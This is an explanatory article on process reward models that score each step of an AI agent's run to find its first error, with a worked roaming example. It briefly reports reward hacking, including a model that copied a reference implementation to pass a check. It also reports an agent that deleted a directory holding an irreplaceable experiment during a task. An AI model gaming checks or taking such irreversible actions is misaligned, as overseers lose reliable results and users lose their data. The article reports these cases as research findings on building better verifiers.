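# Process reward models for finding the first error in an AI agent's run

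## Agent runs, verifiers and the first error

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a piece of work, whereas most automatic graders score only the result. The best-known early examples graded worked solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. An agent can take dozens or hundreds of steps on one task, and a single early mistake can spoil all the later ones. If a process reward model could identify that mistake, a second attempt could start from that step and keep the sound work before it.

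### What a run consists of

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service at a phone company, with a database of customers and lines, a set of tools, and a second language model that plays the customer. On its turn, the agent either sends the customer a message or calls a tool, such as the one that enables roaming on a given line. The tool returns data, a confirmation or an error, and may also change the database. At the end, a program checks the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has working data. In the phone-company tasks, the grade depends only on this check.

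The full record of one such attempt is called a trajectory, or run. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 hand-labelled runs, treats a run as a sequence of messages from the system, the user, the agent and the tools, and counts each agent message as one step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the observation that comes back. In both papers, annotators judge only the agent's part. The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected average 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work in a computer terminal, and the longest reach 200. A prefix is everything in a run up to and including a given step.

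In an invented run of ten steps, a customer abroad has no mobile data. The customer is using line A, and the account also has line B, which belongs to a daughter at home.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greets the customer and asks for the phone number | The number of line A |
| 2 | Looks up the account | Two lines, A and B |
| 3 | Opens the details of line A | Line active, roaming off |
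| 4 | Enables roaming on line B | A success message |
| 5 | Reports that roaming is on and asks for a restart | The customer restarts the phone |
| 6 | Asks whether the data switch is on | It is |
| 7 | Checks the remaining data allowance | Plenty left |
| 8 | Asks the customer to reselect the network | The customer does so |
| 9 | Asks the customer to open a web page | A complaint: still no data |
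| 10 | Advises waiting for the foreign network and closes the case | The run ends in failure |

The run is made up, but agents do make this type of mistake. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a study of how agents recover from their own errors, mentions this same case, in which enabling roaming on the wrong line returns a success message. Of the errors collected for the study from τ²-Bench runs, 18 had a proven fix, and in 17 of those the agent had acted on the wrong entity.

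### Why a mistake can stay silent

The success message at step 4 is true because the system did what the agent asked, but no tool checks whether the request matched what the customer needed. The agent's context now contains a confirmation that roaming is on, and steps 5 to 8 are what a competent human would try next if they believed it. The first contrary evidence appears five steps after the mistake, and even then it looks like a network problem.

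Several experiments have measured how much it matters when a tool fails without an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had succeeded. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents passed the wrong value on to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases after a silent failure, and in none after an explicit one. In the online-shopping tasks of *RITE* (2026), silent errors cut task success to roughly half the rate with correct values.

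These three experiments planted false values in tool results, so they measure whether an agent doubts its tools. The roaming case is arguably harder, because its record contains no false tool result to doubt. For mistakes that agents make unprompted, the best evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, who analysed 2,518 runs. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never acknowledged its first mistake, and when nothing was visibly broken, it caught the error by itself in only about one run in seven. Of the failed software and terminal runs, 84.1% ended on a step that looked correct. The annotators judged each step on the evidence available at that point. A stricter rule that carries errors forward would probably mark many of those final steps as wrong, which would lower the 84.1%.

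In the same study, about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. Searching for a single mistake is much less useful in those runs.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) points out that, for agents in production, a monitor that tracks only final success cannot flag a run until it has already failed. This limitation motivates interest in models that check an agent's work during the run.

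### Outcome models, process models and critics

A verifier is any model that judges another model's work. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared two types in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained an outcome reward model (ORM) only on whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model (PRM) on human feedback about each step. In the notation of *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), an ORM computes a single reward r = R(p, τ) for a problem p and a complete trajectory τ. A PRM returns one score per step.

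The names "outcome reward model" (ORM) and "process reward model" (PRM) can mislead, because some researchers train step-scoring models from final outcomes alone. Below, an ORM is a model that gives one score to a finished run, and a PRM is a model that scores each step or prefix, regardless of how it was trained.

A PRM can also rank whole runs. Lightman and colleagues treat each step's score as the probability that the step is correct, then multiply the scores. Ten steps that each score 0.99 give a product of 0.90. If the fourth step scores 0.1 instead, the product falls to 0.09, so one low-scoring step is enough to give the whole run a low score.

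Step 7 of the roaming run is hard to score on its own, because checking the allowance is harmless in itself but belongs to a diagnosis that has already gone wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid this problem by labelling prefixes instead of isolated steps. A prefix is faulty if it contains an error anywhere, so every extension of a faulty prefix is faulty too. In the example, the prefixes ending at steps 1, 2 and 3 are clean and the other seven are faulty. Finding the first error then means finding the first prefix that the model flags.

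A critic writes comments. The critique model in *Critique-RL* (2025) judges whether an answer to a question is correct and adds advice in plain language, which the answering model uses to revise its answer. For step 4 of the roaming run, where a PRM might output 0.08, a critic would write that line B is the daughter's and that the agent should turn roaming off there and on for line A.

The distinction is not sharp in practice. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a PRM that writes a rationale before each verdict, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists others that justify their scores in prose. A useful way to classify a model is by whether the next component takes its number or its text as input.

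### The first-error task

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes error-finding a task with a single checkable answer. The benchmark has 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to Olympiad level. Twelve language models wrote the solutions, and human experts checked them. Given a problem and a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, a model must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Counting starts from zero, so the mistake at step 4 of the roaming run would have index 3.

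One reason to stop labelling at the first error is that annotators may disagree about the steps after it. Suppose a step computes x = 2 where the right value is 3. The later steps may follow the rules of algebra perfectly but still use the wrong number. One annotator could reasonably call those steps correct and another incorrect, even if both agree on where the first error is. Lightman and colleagues also supervised their PRM only up to the first wrong step, partly to simplify the comparison with the ORM and keep labelling costs down.

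A score for this task has to deal with lazy strategies. A model that always answers −1 is right on every fault-free solution and useless on the rest. Zheng and colleagues therefore compute two accuracies: *a*, the share of faulty solutions for which the model returns exactly the right index, and *b*, the share of fault-free solutions for which it returns −1. The headline score is their harmonic mean,

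F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

which stays low unless both are high. On the school-level problems one of the models they tested, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, found the error in 15.5% of faulty solutions and passed 100% of the fault-free ones. Its F1 is 2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5 = 26.8. Plain accuracy over the same 400 solutions would be about 56%, a respectable-looking number for a model that misses five errors in six.

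"Fault-free" means that every step is right, which is a stronger condition than a right final answer. In the hardest of the four problem sets, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step. This F1 also differs from the usual one, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Rahman and colleagues use the usual F1 for the simpler question of whether a run contains any mistake.

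### Accuracy on agent runs

Fan and colleagues adapted the task to tool-using agents. Each step gets one of three labels: +1 for a correct step that advances the task, 0 for a neutral or exploratory one, and −1 for a wrong or harmful one. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated part of the task. Under this rule, the roaming run has three steps labelled +1 and seven labelled −1.

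First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model and the annotators place their first −1, the label for an error, on the same step, or in which neither uses that label. Unlike F1, it does not balance runs with errors against runs without them, so a model that never flags an error still scores as high as the share of error-free runs. Step accuracy, on AgentProcessBench, is the share of all steps that the model labels correctly. It pools the steps of all runs, so longer runs count for more.

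A model's step accuracy can differ greatly from its ability to find the first error. If a model accepts step 4 of the roaming run and marks every later step as wrong, it labels nine of the ten steps correctly but misses the first error. Its step accuracy is 90%. A model that flags step 4 and then approves steps 5 to 10 has a step accuracy of only 40%, but it finds the first error, which is the information required for a retry.

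"Step accuracy" has a second meaning in this literature. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by teams of agents. The paper uses "step accuracy" for the share of runs in which a method identifies the exact step of the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Every run in the dataset failed, so "no error" is never the right answer. A looser version accepts a guess within a set distance of the true step. With a tolerance of one, step 5 would count as correct for the roaming run.

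### What to do with a failed run

The simplest response to a failed run is to start again from the beginning. This requires knowing only that the run failed, but it discards the good steps along with the bad. Restarting discards three good steps in the roaming run, but 149 in a 200-step run with its mistake at step 150.

Another approach, best-of-N selection, is to run the agent N times and keep the result that a verifier ranks highest. It works only if at least one run succeeds and the verifier can pick it out. Four attempts at the roaming task would take about forty steps.

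The remaining option is to go back to the faulty step. This requires a checkpoint (a saved state of the run) and a rollback (restoring that state). *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint at each decision, containing the agent's context (the text it works from) and the state of its environment. Both have to be restored together, because if only the database were restored, the agent's context would still include a message confirming that roaming was on. The system does carry a short summary of the failed attempt into the new one, so that the agent has a reason to act differently.

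In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), checkpoint *i* is the state immediately before action *i*, so repairing step 4 means restoring checkpoint 4, the state after the first three steps. Dokme and colleagues use "checkpoint" for the state just *after* an error, with the damage still in place, because they test whether an agent can repair it by taking further actions.

AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace but cannot undo calls to outside services. *Planarian* (2026) handles some of those calls by recording a compensating action for each remote change, which in the example would be turning roaming off again on line B. A message that a real customer has already read cannot be rolled back either way.

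These choices lead to three views about verifiers. The first is that a PRM should score every step, because a rollback needs a location and step scores can also rank whole runs. The second is that only the whole run should be scored, because restarting and best-of-N require nothing finer, and a verdict on the result is easier to check than a verdict on a single step. The third is that location matters but should be found by experiment. This means restoring the run at intermediate points, letting the agent finish the task afresh from each (each continuation is a rollout), and looking for the step at which the prefix value, the agent's chance of success from that point, drops sharply. This method doesn't require judging whether a step looks right, but it does require an environment that can be restored and many extra runs to find each location.

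## The case for scoring every step

A final verdict of pass or fail contains only one bit of information, as Rahman and colleagues note. The roaming run would have received the same "fail" if the agent had picked the right line at step 4 and made its only mistake at step 9. Step scores can distinguish these two cases, which is necessary for choosing where a retry should resume.

A step score can also arrive in time to prevent damage. A solver can cross out a bad line of mathematics, but Fan and colleagues point out that tool calls often have irreversible effects, such as a mistaken email or a deleted file. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of plane tickets that the agent cannot refund. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only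 copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the run still counted as solved. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions. The task required none of them, and 75% were irreversible. A keyword scan missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a list of forbidden commands would be a poor substitute for a model that reads the run.

To block an action, a verifier has to judge it before it happens. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a verifier for agents that operate apps and web pages. It receives the current screenshot, the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the goal, but not the action's result. That would be enough to judge step 4 of the roaming run, because the customer had already given the number of line A.

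The decision to block a call depends on how much harm it would do as well as how likely it is to be wrong. *CASEL* (2026), a method for controlling an agent's tool calls, multiplies the estimated probability that a call is wrong by an estimate of the harm it would do. A call with a 40% chance of error and a severity of 0.2 has a risk of 0.08, while a call with a 10% chance of error and a severity of 1 has a risk of 0.10. The second call is riskier even though it is less likely to be wrong. Above a set risk, the agent has to check, ask or abstain instead of executing the call directly. It also can't try irreversible calls in a sandbox first.

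The remaining argument is that going back to the first mistake preserves the good work before it and removes the source of later errors. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Task difficulty probably explains some of this jump, since agents make more errors on hard tasks. The numbers therefore don't show that undoing the first mistake would bring the error rate back to 3%.

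### The founding study

The best-known evidence for step scores comes from mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final results for school-level problems and found that the two methods led to similar final performance. A year later, Lightman and colleagues ran a new comparison with a stronger base model, much more human feedback and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

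They first trained a version of GPT-4 to write solutions with one step per line. Human labellers then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelling obvious errors does little to improve a model, so the team looked for solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, which meant the PRM had scored at least one step wrongly. The team retrained the PRM several times during labelling and used the newer version to choose the next solutions.

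Training used labels only up to the first wrong step, so a correct solution gives a PRM and an ORM the same information, that everything in it is right. From a wrong solution, both get the information that a mistake exists, and the only extra information the PRM gets is the location of the first mistake.

For the main test, the team generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each method picked one solution per problem. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the ORM did so for 72.4%. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, reached 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

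However, these two reward models had different training data. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than PRM800K, while the PRM's data was heavily skewed towards wrong answers. To remove this difference, the team trained much smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. One group was trained on the large PRM's step labels, another on its single verdict per solution, and a third on an automatic check of the final answer. When choosing among 500 solutions, the models trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Verdicts from the large PRM worked better than the answer check, which also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

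The large PRM also did better on new material. On 234 questions from recent school-level science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

This is strong evidence that step labels produce a PRM that is better at ranking finished solutions. But Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose between completed ones, never to restart a solution from its first error. Applying the result to retries assumes that a model which ranks solutions well can also locate the faulty step precisely enough to resume from it.

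### How a model scores a step

*VeriGate* (2026) lists two main kinds of PRM, discriminative and generative. A discriminative PRM outputs a number directly, while a generative PRM writes out its reasoning first.

The discriminative kind uses the internal workings of a language model. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the one at the end of step 4 reflects the first four steps and nothing later. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a marker after each step and feed the hidden state at the marker into a small classifier. The classifier outputs two numbers, *a* for "wrong" and *b* for "right", and the score of step *t* is

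sₜ = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If a = 0 and b = 0.32, the score is 0.58. One pass over the run gives the scores of all its steps.

Other teams score steps differently. At Alibaba, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, read the hidden state at the last token of each step, without a special marker. Lightman and colleagues kept the model's ordinary output layer and trained the model to predict a label as the next token. The model of Jia and colleagues outputs the probability that the prefix is faulty, so a higher score is worse.

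Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small generative verifier with 4 billion parameters. It reads the run, reasons about each step in prose and ends with a list of verdicts, each "correct" or "incorrect".

Web-Shepherd, the PRM for web agents by Kim and colleagues, turns text judgments into a graded score. It converts the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then judges every item as "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". An item's score is the model's probability of "Yes" plus half its probability of "In Progress", and the step's score is the average over the items. For the roaming task, the checklist might be to find the right line, enable roaming and get the data working. Item scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would give a step score of 0.5.

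A reward model seems to judge steps better when it writes before scoring them. Web-Shepherd performed substantially worse when Kim and colleagues trained it without the checklist or without the written feedback. The agent can also use the text to see what to change. Writing requires extra computation at every step, which adds up quickly with a large model. Kim and colleagues put the cost of a search through 812 web tasks with GPT-4o at about $14,000, which is one reason they trained a small model instead.

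A generative PRM doesn't need special training. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give a score between 0 and 1 based on criteria such as relevance to the task and use of the available information.

### From step scores to a run score

Suppose a PRM scores the ten steps of the roaming run as 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.58, 0.71, 0.66, 0.35, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. To compare this run with other attempts, a system has to combine the ten scores into one.

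The product of these scores, which is the rule Lightman and colleagues use, is 0.0008. The minimum and the last score are both 0.15. The mean is 0.58, which seems surprisingly high for a failed run. Yet *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes work on data-analysis agents that typically uses sums and means.

Each rule has a weakness in long runs. The product penalises length. A run of 200 steps that each score 0.99 has a product of 0.13, while a ten-step run with one step at 0.2 and nine at 0.99 has a product of 0.18, so the product ranks the run with an obvious mistake above the clean one. The mean barely changes when one step is bad. If one of the 200 steps scores 0.05 instead of 0.99, the mean falls by less than 0.005. The minimum does not penalise length, but one step wrongly scored low can give a good run a low score.

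Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba found that the best way to combine step scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, taking the product or the minimum makes sense. Other PRMs learn how often the agent reaches a right answer from each point. Multiplying those scores counts the same chance of success repeatedly, while the last score already takes the whole solution into account. In their tests on mathematics, the last score worked better for PRMs trained on success rates, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a model judge.

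Four publicly available process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these models were partly behaving like outcome reward models. Such a model could rank runs well and still be of little use for choosing where to start a retry.

### From step scores to a location

The ten scores can point to different steps, depending on the rule. The last column of the table below comes from a formula that Gadetsky and colleagues use:

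P(first error at step j) = (1 − sⱼ) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sⱼ₋₁.

It multiplies the probability that step *j* is wrong by the probability that every earlier step is right.

| Step | Score | Change from previous step | Probability of being the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.58 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.71 | +0.13 | 0.15 |
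| 6 | 0.66 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −0.31 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.15 | −0.07 | under 0.01 |

The simplest rule is to pick the first step that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, that is step 7, the harmless check of the data allowance, but with 0.6 it is step 4, the real mistake. Because such a small change can alter the result, the threshold has to be chosen using runs in which the error is already known.

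Raising the threshold also causes more false alarms, especially in long runs. If a PRM wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, with each error independent of the others, it will flag at least one step in about 10% of clean ten-step runs and 87% of clean 200-step runs.

Two rules avoid a fixed threshold. One picks the step with the largest drop from the previous score, and the other picks the step with the highest probability in the last column. Both pick step 4 here, although the drop at step 7 is nearly as large. Step 4's probability is only 0.36, so the location is far from certain. Picking the step with the lowest score would be a mistake because it would send the agent back to step 10.

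*ReflexGrad* (2025) is more cautious. Its agent switches to a slower planning process only after several low scores in a row, so a single noisy score cannot trigger the switch. With a threshold of 0.6 and two low scores required, the agent in the roaming run would not switch until step 8. The low streak starts at step 7, so the rule would miss the mistake at step 4. It works better as an alarm than as a way to find the first error.

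A low score is more informative if a better action was available. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* marks a step as a candidate when the agent's action scores low and an alternative from a stronger model scores high. At step 4, the alternative would be to enable roaming on line A. This rule requires extra model calls, but it also supplies the action to try next.

All of these rules have to separate the mistake from the moment it becomes visible. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, distinguishes the "error step", where the problem shows up on the screen, from the "recovery step", the earlier point to which the agent should return. In the roaming run, the error step would be step 9 and the recovery step would be step 4.

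### The retry loop

Once a system has a location, it can use the following loop:

1. Save a checkpoint before each action.
2. Score the proposed action before it runs. If the action is irreversible and the score is low, hold it and ask for approval.
3. If the run fails, or if the scores trigger an alarm, apply a location rule to find the faulty step *k*.
4. Restore checkpoint *k*.
5. Add a short note about what went wrong, and have the agent choose a different action.
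6. Continue from there and score the new steps. Stop when the task succeeds or the budget runs out.

If no step stands out at stage 3, the system can restart from the beginning.

If the agent restarts from step *k* = 4, it keeps its first three steps and can enable roaming on line A. If it restarts from *k* = 7, it keeps six steps, but roaming is still on for line B and the context still contains the misleading success message. The second attempt would probably fail for the same reason as the first. Going back one step too far, to step 3, only makes the agent repeat one lookup. A rule for choosing where to restart should therefore favour earlier steps.

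Repairing a solution instead of replacing it predates its use in agents. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) finds and revises wrong steps one after another, rather than sampling many solutions and selecting one. *WebOperator* (2025) applies step scores to web agents. At each step it generates up to three candidate actions, uses the scores to guide its search among them, and can backtrack to another branch when a path fails.

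In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the agent decides when to go back. Its prompt recommends a rollback when recent actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption that now looks wrong. The prompt also says that going back usually takes less work than patching a bad run, but this is advice, not a measured result. The agent has to notice the problem first, and it seldom does when nothing is visibly broken, which is a good reason to have a separate model check for problems.

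### Correct step or likely success

The main objection to step scores is that they mix the correctness of a step with the agent's chance of success from that point, called the prefix value. Gadetsky and colleagues define their scores as measuring correctness, but note that other researchers use "process reward model" for models that estimate prefix value.

A step's correctness and its prefix value can differ in both directions. Opening the details of line A at step 3 is correct, but its prefix value is close to zero if a network outage prevents any agent from restoring the data that day.

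A wrong step can also have a high prefix value. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, because failing tests and error messages helped them fix it. In the terminal runs, they did so only 19% of the time. A perfect model of correctness would score the first mistake near 0 in both settings, but a perfect model of prefix value would give it an average of about 0.72 in the software runs and 0.19 in the terminal runs. With a threshold of 0.5, the prefix-value model would miss many of the software mistakes.

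The rise from 0.58 to 0.71 at step 5 of the roaming run could also mean several things. If the PRM scores each step by itself, step 5 looks more reasonable than step 4. If it estimates prefix value, the agent has become more likely to succeed. If it scores whole prefixes for correctness, as in the work of Jia and colleagues, the rise must be an error, because a faulty prefix stays faulty.

Jia and colleagues argue that scoring a step by estimated future success makes an error hard to locate, because the score then depends on what happens after the step. The verifier in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* avoids part of this problem by judging an action without seeing its result, so a page that fails to load for unrelated reasons cannot lower the action's score.

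Better definitions don't fully solve the problem, because human labels can also mix the two questions. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if it changes something, is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and takes the task away from any path that could still solve it. The last condition is a prediction about success, and it is hard to reconcile with the 72% of software tasks that agents went on to solve. Fan and colleagues' +1 label requires that a step be correct and that it advance the task. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the difficulty as general, because an agent's action is less clearly right or wrong than a step in mathematics, so researchers have to estimate its correctness from eventual outcomes.

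The objection holds for many existing PRMs, but step scores can still be useful if the designer knows which quantity the model has learned to predict. A threshold suits correctness scores, but a sharp drop is more informative in prefix-value scores. Whether to block an irreversible action depends mainly on whether the action is wrong and how much harm it would do. Whether to roll back also depends on prefix value, because an agent that is likely to fix its own mistake may finish sooner if allowed to continue.

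## The case for scoring only the whole run

Scoring only the whole run avoids the dispute over what a step score measures. Supporters of this approach check only whether the agent completed the task. In the roaming example, they would check whether the customer's phone has working data.

### What a check on the result saves

A program can often do the checking. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models on mathematics problems by having them write the answer in a fixed format, so that a rule can compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company says it uses such rules wherever it can because they are hard to manipulate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and notes that it needs no human feedback.

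Whole-run labels also take less work for people to supply. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps. Supervising its steps requires an expert or a PRM to judge all 12, while supervising its results requires only the final verdict. People labeling whole runs also don't have to decide where one step ends and the next begins, or whether a clumsy but harmless step counts as an error.

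### The 2022 comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers.

The team measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model correctly worked out how many face masks a man needs for two days, but wrote along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

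One version of the model learned by imitating complete solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples and wrote its own solutions. The team kept those that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. The second method used one to four tokens of human labelling per question, compared with hundreds for imitation.

Each version then generated 96 solutions per test problem, and the team chose among them by majority vote or with one of two reward models. One was trained on final answers and the other on 9,856 human labels of individual steps. Both output a score after every step, so the table identifies them by how they were trained.

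| What the solver learned from | How the team chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

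The solver that learned only from right answers did almost as well on final answers, but its reasoning was wrong far more often. The choice of reward model mattered much less. The gap between reasoning error rates of 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to mean anything, because annotators checked only 200 solutions per system and often disagreed. The 4.4% falls to 0.6% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators object, and rises to 8.3% if one objection is enough.

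Surprisingly, the outcome-trained reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the answers-only solver to produce solutions that this reward model scored highly, the solver's trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

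Whole-run labels can teach a model something about steps, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar condition mathematically, finding that the effect weakens when the result depends only loosely on step errors. This is a concern for agents because they often recover from mistakes in software tasks.

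The study also shows how hard step labels are to collect. Annotators only had to mark the first major mistake in a school-level solution, and they could see the correct solution. The team still discarded about 20% of the labels because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback otherwise. Chip design fits the first case because engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption, while judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. Lightman and colleagues later found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder mathematics.

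### How much data whole-run feedback needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning only from verdicts on whole runs does not require vastly more data than learning from step rewards, contrary to the traditional view.

Their learner has a fixed collection of *n* past runs, each with *H* steps. Every step has a hidden reward, and the learner sees only the total *R* for each run. It looks for a function r̂ that assigns a reward to each action in each state, so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. In other words, it minimises

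Σ (r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_H − R)²

over all the runs. The learner can then give these estimated step rewards to any training method that requires step rewards. For any policy (a rule for choosing actions), the error in its estimated value is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n).

Here |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C measures how well the old runs cover the policy's actions. For a given accuracy, the required number of runs grows as H³, which is steep but far slower than exponential. Doubling the length of the runs therefore requires eight times as many of them.

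The important term is C, which depends on how well the old runs cover the individual actions the new policy takes. Suppose the old runs chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. Each action it takes appears in half of the old runs, so C = 2, even though the complete sequence of 20 actions appears in only about one run in a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed that covering the individual actions is enough for whole-run feedback, whereas earlier analyses suggested that the old runs had to cover complete sequences.

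The proof relies on different runs passing through the same state. If r̂ overrates what came before that state and underrates what comes after, the errors can cancel in a single run but not in every combination of beginnings and endings, so they would show up in the totals.

This assumption is doubtful for language agents. If the state is the entire transcript, two runs that differ at step 1 never share a state again, so C becomes as large as it would be for complete sequences. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this for language models that add each new token to their context.

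The proof also assumes that the result is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that for sums, learning from whole-run labels increases the number of runs needed by a factor of H in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a 50-step task would need about 50 times as many runs as with step rewards. But if a run succeeds only when every step is right, the learner may need on the order of 2^H runs, since almost every old run fails and all the failures get the same label. Most agent tasks probably fall between these two cases, because a run can succeed despite some mistakes.

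In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found a similar split for learners that collect their own data. Whole-run feedback is efficient under standard conditions, but in a two-step problem they constructed, it needs exponentially more data than step feedback as the reward function becomes more complex.

Even where the theorem applies, it is about learning a good policy and doesn't guarantee that the learner can locate an error. If step 5 always follows step 4, r̂ can put the penalty for a step 4 mistake on step 5 and still predict every total correctly.

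### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known practical argument for whole-run scoring. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using only automatic checks of the answer and its format. For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the training method compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

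If four of the 16 attempts are right and only the answer counts, each right attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in a right attempt more likely, including any wrong steps, and everything in a wrong attempt less likely. Over many questions, training still favors good habits, because they appear more often in right attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

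The team had also tried PRMs and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A model trained to please a PRM learns to exploit its mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process.

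The team found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. They gave no measurements of this trade-off and cautioned that their failed attempt doesn't prove the approach unworkable.

These objections are weaker for finding errors in agent runs, though judging a step is still difficult. A message or a tool call is a natural step, so defining a step is less of a problem. Reward hacking is mainly a danger when the agent trains against the PRM, which doesn't happen in a system that uses the PRM only to choose a restart point.

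DeepSeek also refused to use learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, again because of reward hacking. Its argument therefore supports exact checks over learned judges more than it supports whole-run scores over step scores. Models can game exact checks too. In *Kevin* (2025), a project to train models to write fast code for graphics processors, an early model often copied the reference implementation to pass the check. Exact checks can also be slow. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long.

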